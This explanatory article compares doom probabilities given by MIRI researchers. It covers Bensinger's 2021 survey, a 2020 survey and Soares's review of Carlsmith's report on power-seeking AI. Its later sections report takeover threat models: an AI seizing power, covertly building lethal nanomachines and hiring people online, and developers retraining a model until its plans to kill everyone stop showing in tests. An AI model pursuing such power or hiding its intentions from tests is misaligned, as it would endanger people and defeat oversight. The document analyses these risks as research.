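# Numerical doom probabilities given by MIRI researchers, and how they compare

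## What a doom probability measures and who at MIRI has given one

A doom probability, usually written p(doom), is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly disastrous outcome. The term began as shorthand on internet forums and reached newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton began warning publicly about the risks of AI. Published figures now range from nearly zero to above 99 percent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has a reputation for figures above 90 percent, but little published evidence supports that reputation. In 2021 the published figures from its researchers were mostly between 70 and 80 percent, and the figures of 95 and 99.5 percent come from press reports in 2025.

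Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had come to think that getting such a system to share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem, now known as alignment. MIRI says it became pessimistic in 2020, when its leaders stopped expecting its existing research, or the field's, to produce results in time. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into warning the public and policymakers.

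Besides Yudkowsky, the MIRI staff most relevant to these figures are Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014, became executive director in June 2015 (announced in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*) and is now president. Soares also wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Bensinger, who joined in 2013 and works in communications, ran a 2021 survey that is the main source of figures from more than one MIRI employee at a time.

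But people at MIRI mostly express their pessimism in words. The central claim of *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's fuller statement of its position, is that if researchers build superintelligence (AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task) with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, largely agreed with the thesis of "doom by default" in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An "expected" outcome could have a probability of 60 percent or 99.9 percent, so two readers who both accept the claim may disagree widely about the risk. *AI Views Snapshots* (Bensinger 2023) asked for more concrete claims and probabilities in these debates and fewer "vague expressions of certainty". Yudkowsky, however, dislikes p(doom) and has asked people to stop trading such figures.

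### Event, condition and deadline

Two doom probabilities are comparable only if they are for the same event, under the same condition, by the same date. People who give these probabilities often don't state all three.

The event can be extinction, in which every human dies. It can be AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control of the future from humans. Or it can be an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Takeover overlaps only partly with the other two, since an AI might seize control and leave people alive, perhaps even comfortable, and a human could use AI to kill everyone without any AI taking over.

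Which event counts as doom can matter more than any disagreement between people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, opened *My views on “doom”* (2023) by saying that the question has many versions. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces two of his answers. He gave a 20 percent probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46 percent probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. At least 26 of those 46 points therefore come from futures in which most people survive the decade. AI Impacts interviewed an anonymous computer science professor on the alignment team of a major AI company about the evidence for AI risk. The professor's answers are even further apart, and a journalist could honestly use them to present the professor as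 a moderate or as an extreme pessimist. They were 25 percent for extinction by 2100 and 85 percent for permanent human disempowerment by the same year.

There is also no settled convention about which of these "doom" means. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80 percent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample was tiny and self-selected, but the result conflicts with the wording of the best-known survey of AI researchers, which put extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" into a single question.

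*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) used the broadest of the three events. It asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because of too little technical safety research and then because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. One respondent pointed out that the phrase covers both a destroyed world and a future far better than the present that could have been better still, and gave a compromise answer. Another answered 50 percent to the second question but added that on a narrow reading the answer would be more like 15. The broad reading included futures that fall short of what was possible because nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI. A reader who sees only "50 percent" can't tell that it covers outcomes far less bad than everyone dying.

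The condition is whatever the speaker assumes to be true before giving a number. A conditional probability takes something as given, such as that somebody builds superintelligence. An unconditional probability is the speaker's estimate all things considered, including the chance that superintelligence comes late or never. To get from the first to the second one needs a further number. Suppose a person gives 95 percent to catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, and 60 percent to somebody building it by a certain date. Leaving aside every other route to catastrophe, and assuming that the catastrophe follows quickly enough to fall before the date as well, the unconditional probability by that date is

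0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, or 57 percent.

The full rule adds a second term for AI catastrophes that happen without superintelligence. If the same person assigns a 5 percent chance to such a catastrophe in the worlds where superintelligence isn't built, the second term is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, which brings the total to 59 percent. The first term usually makes up nearly all of the total.

So one person can give both 95 percent and 57 percent without contradiction, the first as the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives and the second as the overall chance. Two people can also report the same p(doom) while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Someone who gives 60 percent to catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, and 95 percent to its arriving by the date, also gets 57 percent. The first person thinks superintelligence would almost certainly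 be catastrophic but has real hope that nobody will build it in time, while the second thinks its arrival is nearly unavoidable but has a decent chance of going well.

An intermediate condition is that nothing much changes. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025) recommends separating at least two figures, one for doom if we build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and one for doom all things considered. A commenter objected that techniques will have advanced by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so the first figure may greatly overstate the danger of the world's actual path. Someone who expects alignment methods to improve little before then will give nearly the same figure whether it assumes present techniques or later ones.

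MIRI's written position is of this middle kind. Its claim about extinction is conditional on "anything like" the field's current understanding and methods. MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, which suggests a high second factor in the multiplication above. But the same document argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. A person could accept all of this and still put the unconditional probability well below 90 percent if they were hopeful that governments would act.

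Doom probabilities also differ in their deadlines, and many people give none. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several probabilities that people call p(doom), including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200. A commenter on that post described a view on which doom is unlikely before 2030 but likely before 2100, because today's language models will never reach human-level generality but whatever does reach it will be very hard to align. Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI, which Soares reviewed, uses 2070 as its deadline. Christiano's deadline is ten years after someone builds powerful AI.

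Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that a podcast host asked Soares whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that humans won't be around in ten years, and Soares agreed that there was. His answer has a deadline but no stated condition, so it presumably already includes the chance that governments step in. It is compatible with a figure of 95 percent that has no deadline and assumes somebody builds superintelligence. Comparing the two numbers without their conditions and deadlines could make it look as though Soares had softened his view when he may not have.

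### Odds, and why the top of the scale is stretched

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 95 percent is odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1.

| Probability of catastrophe | Odds | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 in 20 |
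| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 1 in 200 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 to 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

Raising a doom probability from 50 to 95 percent cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe tenfold, from 50 percent to 5. Raising it from 95 to 99.5 percent also cuts that chance tenfold, from 5 percent to 0.5, although the increase in percentage points is only a tenth as large.

Odds also show how much evidence a person would need to reach a given level of confidence. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if not. Going from 50 to 95 percent takes evidence with a combined ratio of 19, and going from 95 to 99.5 percent takes a further factor of about 10.5. People who think this way often prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because equally strong evidence always moves the estimate the same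 distance on that scale.

Doom probabilities of 95 and 99.5 percent are practically the same for deciding whether AI deserves alarm, but they are far apart as measures of how sure someone claims to be. Yudkowsky and Soares care about that difference. On their book's website, they correct a remark by Hinton that put Yudkowsky's confidence at "99.999" percent, and they call that level of confidence insane. A 99.999 percent chance of doom would make survival 5,000 times less likely than a 95 percent chance would.

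### Averages of a few answers

Surveys report their results as a mean or a median, and for small groups the two can differ a good deal. If five people answered 5, 10, 20, 30 and 95 percent, the mean would be 32 percent and the median, or middle answer, would be 20 percent. If the most pessimistic person then lowered their answer from 95 to 40 percent, the mean would fall to 21 percent and the median would stay at 20 percent.

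In a large survey, the median describes a typical respondent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the respondents in the survey of AI researchers mentioned above gave 5 percent or more, so the median was about 5 percent. With a handful of people, neither the mean nor the median is very stable. Only five of Bensinger's respondents said they worked at MIRI, and their mean and median on the first question were ten points apart.

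### Who counts as a MIRI researcher

Here, a MIRI researcher is anyone who was on the institute's staff when they gave the number. This definition is slightly broad, since it includes Bensinger, who works in communications. It also includes people much less well known than Yudkowsky and Soares, such as Harms and several technical governance researchers, who appear on MIRI's 2026 staff list, *Team*.

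Advisors do not count as MIRI researchers here. An older staff page, MIRI's *Our Team*, lists Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind among its "spotlighted advisors". In 2023 Krakovna gave an offhand 20 percent for the chance of dying from AI before 2100. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who was once a research advisor to MIRI, puts doom at 99.9 percent or higher. Counting both would stretch the range of "MIRI figures" across most of the scale because of two people who worked elsewhere.

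Former staff members Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen are listed as research staff on the older page but not on the 2026 list. Any estimates they gave while employed at MIRI belong with the MIRI figures, but later ones don't, because people's views can change after they leave and may be part of why they left.

Even a figure from a current MIRI employee is a personal estimate. Bensinger presented the 2021 answers as the views of specific individuals. Respondents reported their own affiliation or left it blank, so those who named no employer may include MIRI employees. Bensinger also writes in a forum profile that the posts there are personal views and not necessarily the employer's, adding, "Though we agree about an awful lot."

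## What five MIRI researchers answered in a 2021 survey

Five anonymous survey answers from May 2021 are the best evidence of how MIRI's research staff as a group saw the odds. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 of them (about 38 percent) replied. The survey grew out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bensinger had quoted a 2017 forecast of how worried other safety researchers were.

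The survey went directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed it on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. The total of 117 recipients is rough, partly because the contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a channel of 85 people and had to guess how many of them qualified. Seventeen of the recipients worked at MIRI. Of the 44 respondents, 27 named an employer, including five who named MIRI and none who named DeepMind.

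### Two questions about lost value

Both questions were about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and they differed only in the cause. In the research question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the misalignment question, it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

For the research question, respondents had to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that puts a huge effort into technical safety. As an example, Bensinger suggested imagining that ten thousand of the best researchers could run as emulated brains and work together for 200 subjective years before anyone built AI of human-level generality. Each answer is therefore an estimate of how much of the risk such an effort would remove. Someone convinced that alignment is impossible in principle should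 answer close to zero, however certain they are of disaster, because no amount of research would help.

The misalignment question is closer to what people usually mean by p(doom), but it excludes losses in which the AI does what its deployer intended, such as a dictator using a perfectly obedient AI to entrench a tyranny forever. A respondent's overall p(doom) could therefore be higher than their answer. It could also be lower, because the question's definition of a loss is so broad.

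Bensinger also didn't tell respondents how large a loss counts as drastic. In the discussion afterwards, Bensinger said that losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies would clearly be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a higher threshold, reserving the term for the loss of most of humanity's potential. A respondent who expects misaligned AI to destroy nearly everything of value would give the same answer under either threshold, so this ambiguity probably matters least for the highest answers.

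Across all respondents, the mean answer was about 30 percent on the research question and 40 percent on the misalignment question, with medians of 20 and 30 percent. Answers to each question ranged from 2 to 98 percent.

### Two answers near 97 percent and three near 70

Before releasing the results, Bensinger asked forum readers to guess them in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), and he later posted the averages for each organisation in the comments. The group sizes and the research figure for respondents who named no employer come from the individual answers, which he published with the names removed.

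| Employer named | Respondents | Mean, research question | Mean, misalignment question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% |
| All named employers except MIRI | 22 | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| None | 16, plus one who gave ranges | 33% | 45% |

The MIRI medians were 80 percent on the research question and 70 on the misalignment question. For the 22 people who named another employer, Bensinger gave medians of 10 and 26 percent. (The individual answers put the first of these at 12.5, which changes nothing important.)

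The five pairs of answers show why the MIRI mean is below the median on one question and above it on the other.

| Research question | Misalignment question | Comment the respondent left |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | The second answer would be about 85% on another reading of "intended" |
| 96% | 98% | None |
| 80% | 70% | Much depends on whether "intended" refers to people's current values or their values after reflection |
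| 50% | 70% | Pictured much better alignment research, but not an ideal effort |
| 26% | 66% | Alignment may be impossible, too costly to compete with, or badly applied |

On the misalignment question, three researchers answered close to 70 percent and two close to 97, so the mean of 80 is not near any individual answer. Those two were far above 90 percent on both questions, while the other three were below it on both. MIRI's reputation for estimates that high therefore already had some basis in 2021, but only a minority of this small sample fits it.

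A reader could work out most of this from the mean and median alone. Five answers with a mean of 80 add up to 400. If the median is 70, the lowest three add up to at most 210, so the top two add up to at least 190. Neither can exceed 100, so both must be at least 90. Similar arithmetic puts the bottom two between 60 and 70. Rounding could shift these limits slightly, but most of the group could not have answered above 90 with roughly that mean and median.

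All five MIRI respondents gave higher answers to the misalignment question than anyone who named another employer. Their lowest answer was 66 percent, and the highest from the other 22 was 63 percent, from someone at CHAI. The two groups did overlap on the research question, where one MIRI answer of 26 percent was lower than several from FHI and CHAI. The five agreed fairly well that misaligned AI would probably ruin the future, but disagreed widely about how much of that danger more research could remove.

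The respondent who answered 26 and 66 percent gave three reasons for the difference. Researchers might solve alignment, but whoever builds the AI might apply the solution poorly or not at all. Aligned systems might always be less capable than unaligned ones, so competition would favour the unaligned ones. Or alignment might be impossible. This person was more optimistic than the other four about how much of the future depends on research, but still pessimistic about the future overall, since roughly 40 of the 66 percentage points came from scenarios in which even ten thousand researchers working for two centuries couldn't prevent disaster.

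One respondent's answer of 50 percent to the research question is probably too low by the survey's own standard. That respondent compared our world with one where alignment research went much better, whereas Bensinger's note described a far larger effort, which would presumably prevent more of the loss and so raise the answer.

The most detailed comment came from the MIRI respondent who answered 98 and 96 percent. This person thought there was a large chance that the people deploying the AI wouldn't care what it did. The respondent still counted a disaster in that case as going against the deployers' intentions, because in the back of their minds even careless deployers would have expected something other than "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips". The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which an AI with a trivial goal converts everything within reach into them.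 If the respondent hadn't counted such cases, their answer to the misalignment question would have been about 85 percent instead of 96.

The same person gave a slightly higher answer to the research question because of a remote possibility that someone deliberately salvages a small amount of value from an otherwise lost future. In that case the AI would have done what its deployers wanted, but the future would still be worth far less than with full alignment.

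Because the published answers carry no names, they don't show whether Yudkowsky or Soares was among the five.

High answers were uncommon outside MIRI. Of the 27 people who said they had done a lot of technical safety research and gave a single figure for each question, only three went above 80 percent on either question. Two were from MIRI and the third named no employer. Nine of the 27 gave at least 66 percent on either question, including all five from MIRI. Outside this group, two more people went above 80 percent, and neither named an employer.

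Forum readers who guessed the results expected MIRI to be the most pessimistic group, but they underestimated the gap. Two readers' guesses were both too low, and far below 90 percent. One predicted MIRI means of 50 percent on the research question and 60 percent on the misalignment question. The other expected a mean of 40 percent on the research question and thought people at MIRI would put total existential risk from AI at about 50 percent.

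### How much weight five answers can bear

Twelve of the 17 MIRI recipients either didn't reply or didn't say where they worked. The mean answer to the misalignment question for all 17 would be 59 percent if those twelve had all answered 50 percent, and 91 percent if they had all answered 95 percent. The five answers show that MIRI researchers didn't all hold the same view, but they can't establish what the typical researcher there believed.

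It is hard to say which way the missing answers would lean. Bensinger warned that some people's views may have affected whether they responded, and he checked whether MIRI staff had replied unusually often. They made up about 15 percent of the recipients and 19 percent of the respondents who named an employer. The difference is small, but it is weak evidence about whether the MIRI staff who responded were typical of their colleagues.

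Respondents may have known that Bensinger worked at MIRI and put a high probability on catastrophe, and Bensinger acknowledged that this could have pushed answers up. The effect might be stronger inside MIRI. Bensinger removed the names before publication, so at least some of the five were presumably answering a colleague who could see who they were. However, one of them was willing to give that colleague an answer of 26 percent.

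Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. One commenter thought a few answers were so high that they might be conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of losing most of the future's value if research falls short, or if AI turns out misaligned. The questions asked for the overall chance of such a loss happening for each of those reasons. A reply to the comment said that at least one person in the field did hold such an extreme view. The long comment from the MIRI respondent who answered 98 and 96 percent also suggests that they understood the questions, since it discusses possible worlds in which the answer to one would be yes and the answer to the other no, as someone estimating the overall chance of each event would. A different MIRI respondent, who answered 96 and 98 percent, left no comment, so we can't check how they read the questions.

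The CHAI respondent who gave 68 and 63 percent wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a different mood, could easily move either figure by tens of percentage points. If the MIRI answers were equally unstable, the difference between 70 and 80 percent means very little, though the difference between 70 and 97 percent is harder to attribute to mood.

Another commenter, drafting a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to cite the survey with the line "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". The MIRI answers are one reason this is good advice. Without those five people, the overall means would fall from 30 to 25 percent on the research question and from 40 to 35 percent on the misalignment question. The means therefore depend heavily on who happened to be on the mailing list.

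The answers also predate ChatGPT, and Bensinger described the survey as a one-off. In August 2025, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* still pointed readers to the survey as a more nuanced attempt than a single p(doom).

### A similar survey with lower answers

Another survey of much the same field produced much lower numbers. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 (56 percent) replied. Their public write-up left out the overall probability of catastrophe, but one of the team gave it in the discussion of Bensinger's results. The mean was 23 percent and the median 10 percent. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 12 percent and the median 5 percent. Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished paper, reported in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) that individual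 estimates ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent.

The 2020 survey's figures ought to have been higher than Bensinger's, because it asked about any existential catastrophe that different choices about AI could have avoided, including wars that AI made worse and deliberate misuse. Bensinger's misalignment question leaves most of that out, yet the mean answer was 40 percent and the median 30 percent.

Part of the difference comes from who answered. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. But the MIRI respondents don't account for all of it, because Bensinger's mean is still 35 percent without them. The people who named other employers had a mean of 28 percent, fairly close to the 2020 survey's 23, but their median of 26 is well above its 10. Bensinger's survey also went to OpenAI, while the 2020 one did not. That doesn't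 explain the higher estimates, since the OpenAI respondents had the lowest mean of any group on the misalignment question. People who had recently left OpenAI may have made more of a difference, since some of them could be among those who named no employer, whose mean was 45 percent.

The format of the answers could matter too. Respondents in 2020 picked from a list that started at 0.0001 percent and had fourteen options below 10 percent but only two above 90. Bensinger, whose respondents could type in any number, pointed out that such a list makes low answers look normal. The member of the 2020 team suggested that the wording also had an effect, because some people may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the definition supplied, while a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely. The same person thought that random noise and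 respondents' awareness of Bensinger's views had probably contributed.

These explanations for the gap between the two surveys do much less to explain the gap within Bensinger's survey. MIRI staff and people at other organisations answered the same questions in the same format there, but their means on the misalignment question were 52 points apart. Pressure from a colleague might account for some of that difference, but it seems unlikely to account for most of it.

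The part of the 2020 survey that Clarke and colleagues published suggests where the disagreement lies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. In one, long associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. The median probability for this scenario was no higher than about 12 percent, similar to those for war, misuse and the other named scenarios. Of the respondents, 69 percent said they had lowered their estimate for it since their first year in the field, though Clarke and colleagues cautioned that some may just have come to think another disaster would happen first.

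Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control from people, in some cases gradually. Together they had a median probability of 50 percent, again assuming that a catastrophe had happened. Half of the overall 10 percent would put the typical respondent's estimate for misaligned AI at about 5 percent, though multiplying medians gives only a rough guide. The lowest of the five MIRI answers to Bensinger's misalignment question was 66 percent.

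## Nate Soares's step-by-step estimate in his review of the Carlsmith report

In 2021, Soares publicly estimated a 77 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and thought this was probably too low. He showed how he reached the figure in his review of a report by Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had worked through the same argument and arrived at about 5 percent.

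### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined one route to catastrophe. People build AI systems that are good at planning but have flawed objectives, and the systems take control from humanity because control would help with almost any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith left out deliberate misuse and other ways AI could ruin the future. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises came true.

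Carlsmith calls the dangerous kind of AI an APS system, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, and it understands the world well enough to see what it could gain from having power over people.

Carlsmith split the catastrophe into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

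| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems might do the work instead |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing might remove most of the bad behaviour |
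| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents might make people careful |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People might regain control after a disaster of that size |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

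Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also warned that the result was unstable. It ranged from about 1 to 40 percent depending on whether he gave the premises low or high probabilities, and his best guess varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

### Where the gap between 5 and 77 percent comes from

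Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises. Soares used that version for his main estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares 2021), which also includes Carlsmith's replies.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
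| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

If we use Carlsmith's six premises instead, the gap is about fifteenfold, the product of 1.3 for timing, 3 for the difficulty of alignment and 3.8 for disempowerment. The small difference comes from rounding in his shorter version.

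Timing matters least on either version, and most of the disagreement is about what happens once these systems exist. If Carlsmith had used Soares's 85 percent for timing and kept his own other two figures, his total would have risen only from 4.6 to 6 percent. Using only Soares's figure for the difficulty of alignment would have raised it to 12 percent, and using only Soares's figure for disempowerment would have raised it to 22 percent.

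If we set timing aside by assuming that APS systems become feasible by 2070, Soares's probability of catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, and Carlsmith's is 7 or 8 percent, depending on which version we use. In odds, that is about 9 to 1 in favour of catastrophe for Soares and about 13 to 1 against it for Carlsmith. Soares's overall figure of 77 percent, which looks moderate given MIRI's reputation, is lower than 90 percent only because it includes the chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070.

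Soares's 77 percent estimate leaves a 23 percent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070. Fifteen of those 23 points come from APS systems not arriving by then, and only about eight from people building them and avoiding disaster. He described most of the chance of survival as coming from "we have more time than I expect". When Carlsmith asked about AI that arrived after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

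Bensinger gave an even higher conditional figure when Carlsmith first circulated the draft. He expected catastrophe with more than 95 percent probability if the first AI systems able to match top scientists in at least two unrelated hard sciences were about as opaque as GPT-3, and if nothing had upended the world order before then. He thought both conditions were likely but had no unconditional figure he felt as confident in.

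Soares replaced Carlsmith's definition of an APS system with his own, more demanding idea of a dangerous AI, one capable of long and deep enough chains of thought to invent things such as lethal nanotechnology. The two may therefore have disagreed about timing by more than the gap between 85 and 65 percent. Soares acknowledged that picturing scarier systems may also have raised his figure for disempowerment.

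### Soares's reasons and Carlsmith's replies

All of Soares's figures depend on his view of how much an AI could achieve by thinking. He believes that a sufficiently capable system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to overcome everyone else. In his example, an AI designs tiny machines that spread unnoticed until they are in every human bloodstream, then kill everyone at once. Cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins to order, so he thinks the main obstacle is understanding protein folding well enough. An AI with an internet connection could obtain money anonymously and hire people to do the laboratory work.

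People trying to use AI to prevent such a disaster would need their system to stop anyone else's AI from destroying the world, and then to leave control with some process that could make the future go well. An AI indifferent to people has many more options, because it doesn't need to be careful about what it destroys.

Carlsmith found it harder to tell such stories without nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking. An AI that relied on persuasion, economic productivity or seizing conventional weapons seemed to him much less certain to win. Soares answered that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics were together easily enough.

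Soares also expects abilities to arrive in jumps. He argues that a nanomachine design that is 90 percent of the way to working doesn't produce machines that are 90 percent as effective. He said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers, and that a million hours of work by six-year-olds couldn't replace it. Carlsmith pointed out that aeroplanes also, in a sense, jumped from not flying to flying, but the first ones travelled only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually. He was more persuaded by the comparison with six-year-olds, and thought a tenfold increase in the size of an AI model might produce a similar difference in the quality of its thinking.

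#### Timing

Soares thought that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. He thought that sceptics in 2021 struggled to name specific obstacles that remained. Fifteen years earlier, they could name tasks that AI couldn't do, such as recognising images, playing Go or writing simple programs, and AI had since done nearly all of them. He would not have been very surprised to learn that some group was on the brink of human-level AI, although he knew of none that was.

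Carlsmith compared AI with the effort to emulate a human brain on a computer. Neuroscience had made impressive progress for more than 50 years, but researchers might still be less than halfway to emulating a brain. He also doubted that people understood AI well enough to recognise any technical obstacle. But he didn't defend his 65 percent at length, since his report had mostly taken it from other people's work.

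#### Difficulty of alignment

Soares's 95 percent for this premise only requires alignment to be too hard to solve between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He thought that window would be short, so alignment wouldn't have to be extraordinarily hard. He compared hoping that alignment would be easy to thinking "maybe my code won't have bugs". He also compared AI training to evolution, which selected humans very strongly for reproduction but produced people who invented condoms.

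Soares gave little weight to the requirement that an unsafe system look attractive to deploy. He imagined developers finding that an AI was drawing up plans to kill everyone, and retraining it until the plans no longer showed up in their tests. He also imagined a company releasing a system it knew to be unsafe because a foreign government had already copied and deployed it. He expected the staff who saw the problem to have too little influence to stop any of this.

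Carlsmith found the scenario with the foreign government easy to imagine, but he thought leaders of AI companies who saw literal plans to kill everyone would do much more than retrain the model. He also gave some probability to alignment being fairly easy, because AI systems might just do what their developers train them to do. Unlike evolution, developers would be trying to prevent other goals from developing. He expected researchers to have years of experience with increasingly capable systems, which would give them evidence about the real problem and AI tools to help solve it.

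One reader of the exchange thought Soares had not given a decisive argument that advanced AI would develop the wrong goals despite its training. The reader wrote that strong confidence in disaster was unjustified if the question was as hard to settle as both men seemed to accept. Another reader answered that poor global coordination was a bigger reason for pessimism. That is closer to Soares's own view, in which moderately difficult technical work fails because institutions handle it badly, so his 95 percent is largely a forecast about governments and companies.

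#### Disempowerment

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most about whether a very damaging failure would become a total one. Carlsmith thought there was a large difference between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control. A trillion-dollar disaster could be a warning shot, an accident that alarms the world without ending it.

Soares doubted that there would be many warning shots, because if abilities arrive in jumps, few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. He also expected the world to waste any warnings it got. Covid-19 had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he bet that governments still wouldn't end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even though only a few academics stood to benefit from it. With AI, enormous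 business interests would fight to continue development.

Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he also pointed to nuclear power, where much smaller disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had provoked a strong reaction. He asked Soares to imagine a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before the world stopped it by turning off the internet. Carlsmith could easily imagine research bans after that, and even countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed such an event might be enough to prompt that kind of response, but thought it unlikely that an AI would be capable of that much harm and no more.

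Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how governments would respond partly because they disagree about jumps in ability. Carlsmith moved a little towards Soares here. He said he had been thinking of revising his 40 percent for the fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and total disempowerment were probably more closely linked than he had allowed for.

### The multi-stage fallacy

Soares also thought that Carlsmith's method committed the multi-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for underestimating an event's probability by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a conditional probability. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50 percent. With *n* steps, the product is then about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the event is, which gives 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith's 5 percent is between those two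 figures.

Adding conditions lowers the total even when each one is very likely. A commenter on the published reviews of Carlsmith's report noted that anyone can add trivial conditions to an argument, such as the universe not having ended in the meantime. Ten such conditions at 99 percent each reduce the total by about a tenth.

Correlation between the steps makes the problem worse. If the early premises come true, there is probably an underlying reason that also makes the later ones more likely. Suppose companies have built dangerous systems and are eager to deploy them despite obvious problems. That is evidence that the world is handling AI badly, so it should also raise one's probability that the world would mishandle a warning shot. It's easy to write "assuming the earlier premises are true" beside a probability without changing the probability nearly enough.

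Soares tested himself by quickly estimating all six premises at 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent instead of 77. Splitting the same beliefs into more steps lowered the result by eight points, even though he was watching for this effect.

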